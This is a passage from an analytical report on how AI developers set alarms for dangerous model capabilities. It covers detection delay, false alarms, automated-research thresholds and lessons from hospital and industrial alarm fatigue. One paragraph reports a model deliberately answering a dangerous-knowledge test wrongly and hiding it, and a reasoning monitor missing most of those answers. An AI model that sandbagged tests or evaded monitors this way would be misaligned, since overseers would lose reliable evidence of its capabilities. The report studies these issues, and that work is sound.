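| Astra, cyberattack (Critical) | August 2026 | Confirmed by OpenAI in September 2026 |

One confirmed alarm and no refuted ones is weak evidence that a procedure's alarms are usually true. Astra's result would be only about 3.5 times as likely if 69% of the procedure's alarms were true as if 19% were. Even if all four alarms eventually proved true, the real share of true alarms could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence.

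The four alarms are also not independent. Three came from one company, two of those three concerned the hacking skills of related models, and the two weapons alarms relied on similar biology tests.

True alarms are also easier to resolve than false ones. OpenAI could confirm its alarm about Astra by having the model break into a browser once. To refute an alarm, a developer has to show that a model can't do something, however skilfully people use it. Testers may find this harder as models improve. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A low score on a retest would therefore be weak evidence that the original alarm was false. Because hacking alarms are easy to confirm and weapons alarms are hard to settle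 either way, the share of true alarms would be higher among resolved cases than in the whole record if several unresolved alarms were false.

Developers also judge their own alarms, and their incentives conflict. A company has reason to confirm an alarm, because doing so advertises its model, and refuting the alarm would mean admitting that it delayed or restricted a product for nothing. But refuting the alarm would also let it drop expensive safeguards. Many alarms may never be confirmed or refuted, because by the time better evidence arrives, the company has moved on to a stronger model that needs the safeguards anyway.

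With ten resolved and independent alarms, an observer could usually tell a procedure that is right one time in five from one that is right two times in three, because the first would average two true alarms and the second about seven. Developers have resolved one alarm in the 19 months since Anthropic's, and at that rate ten would take about 16 years. They could reach ten sooner by announcing, with each alarm, a date by which outside testers will report whether it was true.

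## What late detection costs

The strict criterion in the worked example misses three in four dangerous models. But a developer that tests every new model gets repeated chances to notice that its models have crossed the threshold, and it will probably do so eventually as they become more capable. For a series of improving models, the harm from a missed alarm therefore depends on the detection delay, the time between a real crossing and the developer's declaration of it.

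### How far ability runs ahead of the tests

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a simple model of this delay. It represents danger as a single number, y, which rises as AI improves, and assumes the developer has tests for every level of y. Tests for levels the AI has reached detect danger at a rate r per unit of y, and tests for higher levels detect nothing.

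If r is the same everywhere and the threshold is at y*, the probability that the developer has detected the crossing by the time true ability reaches y is

1 − exp(−r(y − y*)).

On average, detection comes 1/r units after the crossing. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, while danger rises by one unit per time step. The better tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weaker ones after 1.5. (The formula gives 2 steps for the weaker tests, but the scale stops five units above the threshold, and the average leaves out the 8% of crossings that these tests never detect.)

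They then suppose that both sets of tests become much less sensitive one unit above the threshold, because nobody has built tests for the most dangerous abilities. The weaker tests now miss the crossing 40% of the time. Their average delay for the crossings they catch falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the late detections have turned into misses. A developer that reported this average would seem to have improved.

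Tests of AI research ability may be losing sensitivity in this way. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Bova and colleagues expect competition to make the problem worse, because companies hurrying to release a model have little time to build difficult tests. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. A developer that tests only around a distant threshold can't see its models approaching it.

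The model leaves out false alarms to keep the mathematics manageable. Under this assumption, a more sensitive test is always better, so developers can't use the model to decide how much evidence to require.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Statisticians who study quickest detection have worked out how much delay a developer must accept to make false alarms rarer. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for quickly detecting when a factory's production process had gone wrong. An inspector keeps a running total. Each new result adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the result is more typical of a faulty process and negative if it is more typical of a sound one. The total never drops below zero, and the inspector sounds the alarm when it reaches a set limit. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real faults.

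Gary Lorden, an American mathematician, showed in 1971 how much later they come. When false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is roughly

ln(γ) / I tests,

where γ is the average number of tests between false alarms and I is the information per test, meaning the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio once the process has gone wrong. For bell curves of equal width, I is d′²/2, which is 1.125 for the test in the worked example.

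| False alarms the developer tolerates | Delay in tests | With monthly tests | With half-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 20 tests | 2.7 | 2.7 months | 16 months |
| One per 100 tests | 4.1 | 4.1 months | 25 months |

Making false alarms five times rarer lengthens the delay by only about half. Improving the test has a larger effect, since doubling d′ cuts the delay by three-quarters. Testing more often also shortens the delay considerably, even though it creates more chances for a false alarm. A developer that accepts one false alarm in ten years can allow one per 20 tests if it tests twice a year, but only one per 120 if it tests monthly. The delay is then 16 months with half-yearly tests and about 4.3 months with monthly ones.

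These figures are rough because Lorden's formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. Suppose a developer judged each test separately and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Each test would have a 44% chance of catching a dangerous model, so catching one would take 2.3 tests on average. Page's method can't be slower than that, since George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. The 2.7 in the table is therefore somewhat too high. Page's method has a clearer advantage at one false alarm per 100 tests, where judging each test separately would take 4.9 tests on average.

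The formula also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If a developer runs the same saturated virology exam every month, a safe model will pass it every time, and the running total will keep rising even though the repeated results are really a single piece of evidence.

Lorden's calculation assumes that scores jump once, at the crossing, and then stay at their new level. AI models keep improving, so each later model will be easier to recognise as dangerous, which shortens the delay. Models just below the threshold will also set off more false alarms than the formula implies. Many of those alarms would come one or two releases early, so the developer would soon have needed the safeguards anyway.

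### Delay and the pace of progress

Anthropic has released its most capable models ten to twelve weeks apart. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 9 June, its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. At that rate, a company that takes 2.7 months to detect that a model has crossed a threshold will release about one more top model in that time, and a company that takes 16 months will release about six.

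Release dates can also understate a company's progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. For dangers that arise inside a company, such as theft or automated research, the delay starts when staff begin using a model.

The danger from late detection depends on how much ability a developer's models gain during the delay, which is the delay multiplied by the pace of progress. The developer can therefore limit the danger by detecting sooner that a model has crossed a threshold or by developing models more slowly. Amodei argues for slowing down "enough to navigate it safely", and wants laws to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people.

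The developer also needs time to build safeguards after the alarm, unless it prepared them beforehand. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and first put ASL-3 protections on a model 20 months later. A company can move faster if it accepts cruder safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

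AI may speed up some of this work too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as violating privacy, and for each it found training changes that improved scores on the chosen benchmark without making the models less capable. But researchers already had benchmarks for these failures. We can't infer much from this result about how quickly a company could deal with a danger that nobody has learned to measure, or secure its buildings against spies.

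Companies can also be slow to notice that their safeguards aren't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the company also retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Checking whether a filter is on should be much easier than recognising a new ability. If noticing the missing filters took 11 months, the delays in the table, which assume that someone runs the right test on schedule, are probably too short.

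### Delays that nobody can undo

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can add filters or cut off access on the day it detects a dangerous capability. The harm from late detection therefore grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Some of the harm is permanent, because the developer can block further answers to an attacker but can't take back the ones the model has already given.

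Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. A later alarm might still usefully warn hospitals or governments, but the developer can no longer prevent misuse itself, so it should run its most demanding tests before release. If three independent tests each have a d′ of 1.5, their average has a d′ of about 2.6. A developer that hosts its own model could reasonably run the second and third tests after release, but one that publishes the weights would get much less benefit from running them that late.

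Theft falls between these cases, because the chance of it builds up over time. Better security no longer helps once a model's weights have been stolen. Suppose a dangerous model has ordinary security, and thieves have a 2% chance each month of stealing its weights. If the developer takes 2.7 months to detect the danger, there is a 5% chance that the weights have already been stolen. If detection takes 16 months, the chance is 28%.

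A developer should therefore accept more false alarms before an irreversible step than before one it can reverse. Anthropic similarly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in the argument about misaligned models in its August risk report. Acceleration in AI research is hard to classify as either, because a company can slow down after a late alarm but its staff can't unlearn the methods they found in the meantime.

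### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best-documented case of possible late detection. One way to meet it is if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation. Zinner explains that Anthropic has to compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

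In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that it had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low and put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" (quoted by Zinner). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, says the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in it.

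METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The two organisations were close on the facts and differed mostly on the criterion. If an estimate is just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is less than half, but it could easily be a third. Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm would have declared the threshold met in August, while someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would have waited. "Less than a factor of 2" was an accurate summary of Anthropic's central estimate,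 but readers couldn't tell from it how close the call was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, looked at more recent evidence. Brinsa reports its main figures:

| METR's finding | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising) |
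| Pace since October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Share of the increase in pace due to AI, by October 2026 | Roughly 80% |

METR relied on more than the index, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic made the redactions to avoid speeding up its competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

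The index also shows why an alarm based only on observed progress would be slow. After about a year of faster progress, the confidence interval still reached down to 1.5. A company that waited until the whole interval was above 2 would still be waiting, even if the pace had doubled months earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the estimates' rise from at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks before METR's assessment, to 1.7 in another card, to 1.9 once METR included Anthropic's newest internal models. Anyone who looked only at public models could have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

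In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic, however, wrote in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner).

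The next day, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the first version of the filing, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

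If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic was at least 17 weeks late in declaring it. At twice the old pace, AI would have made nearly eight months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. If the company is right that even Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, the alarm was early. Any delay has probably done little harm so far, since METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low and the threshold is meant as an early warning.

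A delay of the same length could do more harm later, when AI may be speeding up AI research. Cotra argues that to double the overall pace of AI progress, AI would have to speed up researchers' work by much more, perhaps tenfold, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and new ideas get harder to find. Faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research again. If progress reached four times the old rate, 17 weeks would bring as much progress as almost 16 months did before.

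### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic's November alarm was a forecast, which can come before the threshold is crossed. Measured progress is a lagging indicator, as Anthropic acknowledges in its filing, because the research behind an acceleration is finished by the time a benchmark shows it. Anthropic's plans for this threshold also need preparation. For example, Zinner describes a plan to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to look for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or the AI systems themselves.

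The rule for sounding an alarm can account for the time it takes to build safeguards. If they take T months, the developer should start building them when the probability that a model will have crossed the threshold T months from now exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). Here C_FA is the loss from each month of unneeded safeguards, and C_miss is the loss from each month without needed ones.

Suppose a developer expects its model to cross a dangerous capability threshold in 12 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and its safeguards take 4 months to build. Each month of unneeded safeguards is a loss of 1 unit, and each month without needed ones is a loss of 20. The developer should have the safeguards ready in 5.3 months, when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold reaches 4.8%, so it should start building in about 6 weeks. Its expected loss is then about 8 units. If it instead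 waits for its tests to detect the crossing, which takes 2.7 months, and then builds for 4 months, it goes 6.7 months without protection and loses about 134 units.

At these costs, the forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. If the crossing came four years later than expected, the unneeded safeguards would cost the developer about 55 units, still much less than 134. But if responding a month too early costs as much as responding a month too late, for instance because the response is to halt development, the developer should have its response ready at 12 months. Acting on the forecast would then be worse than waiting for the tests if the crossing came more than 6.7 months later than expected. Forecasts are therefore a good reason to start building safeguards, but a weaker reason to halt development.

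Forecasts can also miss a crossing. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company that relied on those forecasts alone would not have raised the alarm as the measured pace approached double. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem because either an observed or an expected doubling can trigger the alarm. This shortens the delay, but it also gives the company two ways to raise a false alarm.

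Outsiders have more trouble checking a forecast than a measurement. METR could examine the data behind the August report and calculate its own figure. But Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and the filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. If a predicted doubling never appears, Anthropic can always say it is still to come. The company could fix this by publishing a forecast with a date and a size, for example that its index will rise at twice the old rate by June 2027, and letting METR check the result.

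## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

The calculations so far count every false alarm as the same loss. But if people respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms, each false alarm also makes later true alarms less useful, and a lenient criterion is worse than calculated. Hospitals are a good place to look for this effect because staff hear alarms all day and researchers can often tell afterwards which ones mattered.

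### How few alarms need action

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm over 31 days for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco. They counted about 2.6 million. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

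Specialist nurses then checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recordings and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, produced 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the rest were too, so the high rate doesn't depend on that one patient.

Many of the true alarms didn't matter either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for it in hospital unless it lasts at least 30 seconds. There were 3,527 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, not counting 334 from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12, about one in 300, were for true episodes that lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, one of whom survived to leave hospital.

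*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports how many alarms were correct and how many needed action. In a children's intensive care unit, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13% needed action. On an ordinary children's ward, 39% were correct and 1% needed action. Better sensors would remove only some of the needless alarms in intensive care. Most of the rest sounded because a patient had crossed a limit set at a level where no action was needed.

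The best-supported finding about alarm fatigue is that most hospital alarms need no action. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention, according to Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*. The studies behind this finding are observational, but that hardly matters because counting alarms doesn't require a control group.

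The imbalance is partly deliberate. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers purposely choose alarm settings with low specificity. Manufacturers have good reason to fear blame for a missed cardiac arrest, and their own staff don't have to respond to the alarms.

### Whether needless alarms slow nurses down

Bonafide and colleagues also filmed 36 nurses looking after 40 children, for 210 hours in total. They timed how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm went off with no staff present. They compared this response time with the number of needless alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times estimated by their statistical model.

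| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the difference was mostly in the slowest responses. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than after fewer than 30. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes after fewer than 30 needless alarms. An average would hide these long delays, which are the most likely to hurt a patient.

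Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but other factors could too. The study was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or how ill the children were, and a nurse on a busy shift may hear more alarms and have less time to answer them.

The same team then ran a larger study that did adjust for such factors. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children in one unit. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, and 50 of them, about one in 235, needed action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the adjusted median response time as 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

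Other factors did affect response time. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, which is the sort of prioritising that graded alarms are meant to encourage. Nurses with only one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, while those with more than two took 10.6. If an earlier alarm from the same child had needed intervention, nurses took 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. The researchers suggest that nurses respond according to an intuitive judgement of how likely an alarm is to be serious.

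If so, the nurses were in effect a second test applied to whatever the monitors flagged, and they judged well. They responded to the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. But that average comes from at most 50 alarms, too few to rule out an occasional disastrous delay.

Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, half the time more experienced nurses took. The experienced nurses may have alarm fatigue that builds up over years instead of hours, or they may be better at recognising alarms that can wait. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

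The two studies are good evidence that nurses respond slowly to most alarms, and faster to those they have reason to think are serious. They are weak evidence that a burst of needless alarms slows nurses down for the rest of the shift, because that association disappeared in the larger, better-controlled study.

### Drug warnings that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact dangerously, but doctors can override the warning. A systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 56% and 96% of these warnings. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

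A doctor can override a warning and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If the doctors did what they wrote, they followed the warning's advice in most of these overrides.

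Even the most serious warnings are often unnecessary. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" warnings at a large teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 88% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Half of all the warnings concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner.

Doctors do sometimes override warnings they should follow, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and doctors there still overrode 60% of the remaining ones. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode warnings most often, and judged 32% inappropriate. Some put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. This sample probably overstates how often a typical doctor makes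 such a mistake, because it includes only the most frequent overriders.

All these studies are observational, and none shows whether doctors would have made fewer mistakes with fewer warnings. The answer depends on whether they ignore alarms at random or mostly ignore false ones. In the earlier worked example, where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient criterion does better than the strict one unless staff ignore more than about two-thirds of its alarms at random. Doctors ignore more than that, but if the alarms they ignore are mostly false, a lenient criterion can still do better even with a very high override rate.

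### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the medical software company Epic to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that its first version had flagged 18% of patients over 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, gives its sensitivity as 33%, its specificity as 83% and its positive predictive value as 12%.

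The model therefore had many false alarms and many missed alarms because it discriminated poorly between patients with and without sepsis. These figures imply a d′ of only about 0.5. Changing the criterion could not have fixed both problems, since catching 90% of cases at that d′ would mean flagging nearly four in five patients without sepsis.

Doctors had also noticed many of the cases that the model caught. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicions. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. At one major health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the model's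 alerts in 2023.

Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which they considered imprecise. As with capability thresholds, the error rates depended on what counted as a true case.

A rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has a much better reputation. Researchers followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for severity of illness. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies mortality of roughly 14% rather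 than 18%.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't show whether TREWS is the better alarm. The Michigan study measured how accurately Epic's model identified sepsis, not whether its alerts affected survival. The TREWS mortality analysis included only patients who had sepsis and whom the system had flagged, so it did not measure false alarms or missed cases. It supports the narrower claim that patients do better when staff respond quickly to a true alarm.

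Even that claim isn't certain, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick response. Wards that confirm alerts quickly may also have more staff or give better care in other ways, and adjusting for how sick patients were wouldn't remove those differences.

*When the algorithm passes the test* suggests that TREWS did better largely because its developers designed it with nurses and doctors. This is plausible, but the article acknowledges that the systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of 20 clinicians at one hospital, notes that TREWS replaced a simple pop-up warning there. Staff may have welcomed any improvement on that.

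Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review of machine-learning sepsis alerts, found that only three of 11 studies measured patient outcomes or care in practice. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in standard care. Randomisation makes this better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but the result doesn't show that they save lives.

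Epic has since released a second version of its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each system, the researchers chose the criterion that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
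| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Implied d′ | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, yet at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms were true there than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer. A hospital also can't safely copy another's alarm threshold. Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

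Even the 60% is a generous estimate. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity to between 42% and 54%, depending on the health system.

### Deaths linked to alarms

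In 2010, a patient at a well-known American medical centre died after a cardiac arrest. Monitors had given several low heart rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

In April 2013 the Joint Commission issued a national alert about such cases. According to the patient safety organisation ECRI, hospitals and other providers had reported 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths and 13 cases of permanent loss of function. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) also mentions more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a Food and Drug Administration database.

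These figures don't accurately measure deaths from alarm fatigue. Hospitals under-report such events, so the figures are too low. The "alarm-related" category also covers more than fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists other alarm problems, including devices that sound alike and default settings that nobody has changed. The databases also don't show how many of these patients would have survived with fewer alarms.

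Surveys don't show whether alarm fatigue causes medical errors. *The Relationship Between Alarm Fatigue and Medical Error Tendency* used questionnaires in which 250 intensive care nurses rated themselves. An overworked nurse might report both more fatigue and more errors, even if neither caused the other. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a broad review of the research, also found no universally accepted definition of alarm fatigue, and some of the publications it covered gave none.

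Alarm fatigue has probably killed patients, as the 2010 case suggests, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many. We also don't know how many patients the same alarms have saved, and a hospital would need both numbers to decide how sensitive to make its alarms.

### Fewer alarms without more misses

Hospitals can remove some alarms at almost no risk. One cardiac unit in the San Francisco study monitored the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat that can shift when the heart muscle is short of blood. By definition, a shift counts as a sign of this only if it lasts at least a minute, but 91% of the unit's 6,196 ST alarms ended sooner. If the monitors had waited a minute before sounding, they would have avoided nearly all of these alarms without missing any episode that met the definition. The real alarms would have come a minute later, which may be acceptable for this condition but not for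 a stopped heart.

Widening the limits is riskier. The unit's monitors sounded only when the ST segment shifted by 2 millimetres, although a shift of 1 millimetre can be a warning sign. The wider limit must have silenced some alarms that met the definition, and the unit still had about 200 ST alarms a day. With a one-minute delay, the unit might have been able to lower the limit again and catch more real episodes with fewer alarms overall.

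Adjusting alarm settings for individual patients can achieve even more in a few cases. One patient in the study had a persistent irregular heartbeat, which staff presumably knew about, and a heart rate around 130 to 135. The alarm limit was 130, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that nurses could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular rhythm warning to a silent message. Neither change would have hidden anything new about the patient until the heart rate rose above 150.

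Better use of existing data can reduce false alarms without changing the alarm limits. The patient who triggered 5,725 rhythm alarms had a weak signal in six leads but a usable one in the seventh. Software that checked all seven could have avoided many false alarms and would have been less likely to misclassify movement, such as brushing teeth, as a dangerous rhythm. Using the extra lead raises d′, so false alarms can fall without causing more misses.

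Suppressing repeated alerts also helps, but it can cause misses if the suppression lasts too long. Wong and colleagues calculated that suppressing further sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number, though the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. At three of the four health systems, the first true alert typically came less than eight hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis (1.9 hours at Emory). If a nurse wrongly dismissed that alert, a second one usually wouldn't come in time. A hospital could reduce this risk by ending the suppression early if the patient's score rose substantially.

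There is less evidence on how these measures work in practice. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review from August 2026, found nine suitable studies published since 2021. It lists designs such as quality improvement projects, surveys and interviews, but no randomised trials.

*Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) describes a children's hospital that cut its alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. The summary comes from Philips, a monitor manufacturer with an interest in the subject. Nurses were more satisfied, and emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change. The cut therefore did no visible harm, but it did not visibly reduce harm either, as it should have if alarm fatigue had been causing many of those emergencies. Serious events are rare enough that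 a before-and-after comparison at one hospital could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

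## Alarms in industry, transport and public warning

Hospital studies can seldom show that needless alarms caused a particular death. Investigators of industrial and transport accidents come closer, because they can often work out which alarms sounded, who noticed them and how they responded. But their reports cover only disasters, so they don't show how often the same alarms prevented one.

### Control rooms with too many alarms

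In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water, and its operators turned a minor fault into a serious accident by cutting back the emergency cooling. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One shift supervisor testified that even during normal operation, at least 52 alarms were always lit.

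Fewer alarms might not have been enough. The operators most needed to know that their cooling water was turning into steam, and no instrument showed this directly. The commission also criticised their training and found the written procedures confusing.

In July 1994 an explosion damaged Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists among the causes a valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open, and displays that gave operators no overview of the process. The number of alarms also made the operators' response less effective. According to *Better Alarm Handling*, a guidance sheet from the same regulator, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

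Operators at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, had got used to 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note, reports that one incident there produced 8,500 alarms.

Industry responded by limiting how many alarms one operator should receive. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published its guide in 1999, and the International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, according to the control-system manufacturer ABB. The EEMUA guide, *Alarm Systems*, is now in its fourth edition (2024). Both documents set a target average of about one alarm every ten minutes. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it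 and see the correction work. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The Energy Institute compares these limits with alarm rates in several industries, using figures from the software supplier Matrikon.

| | EEMUA limit | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
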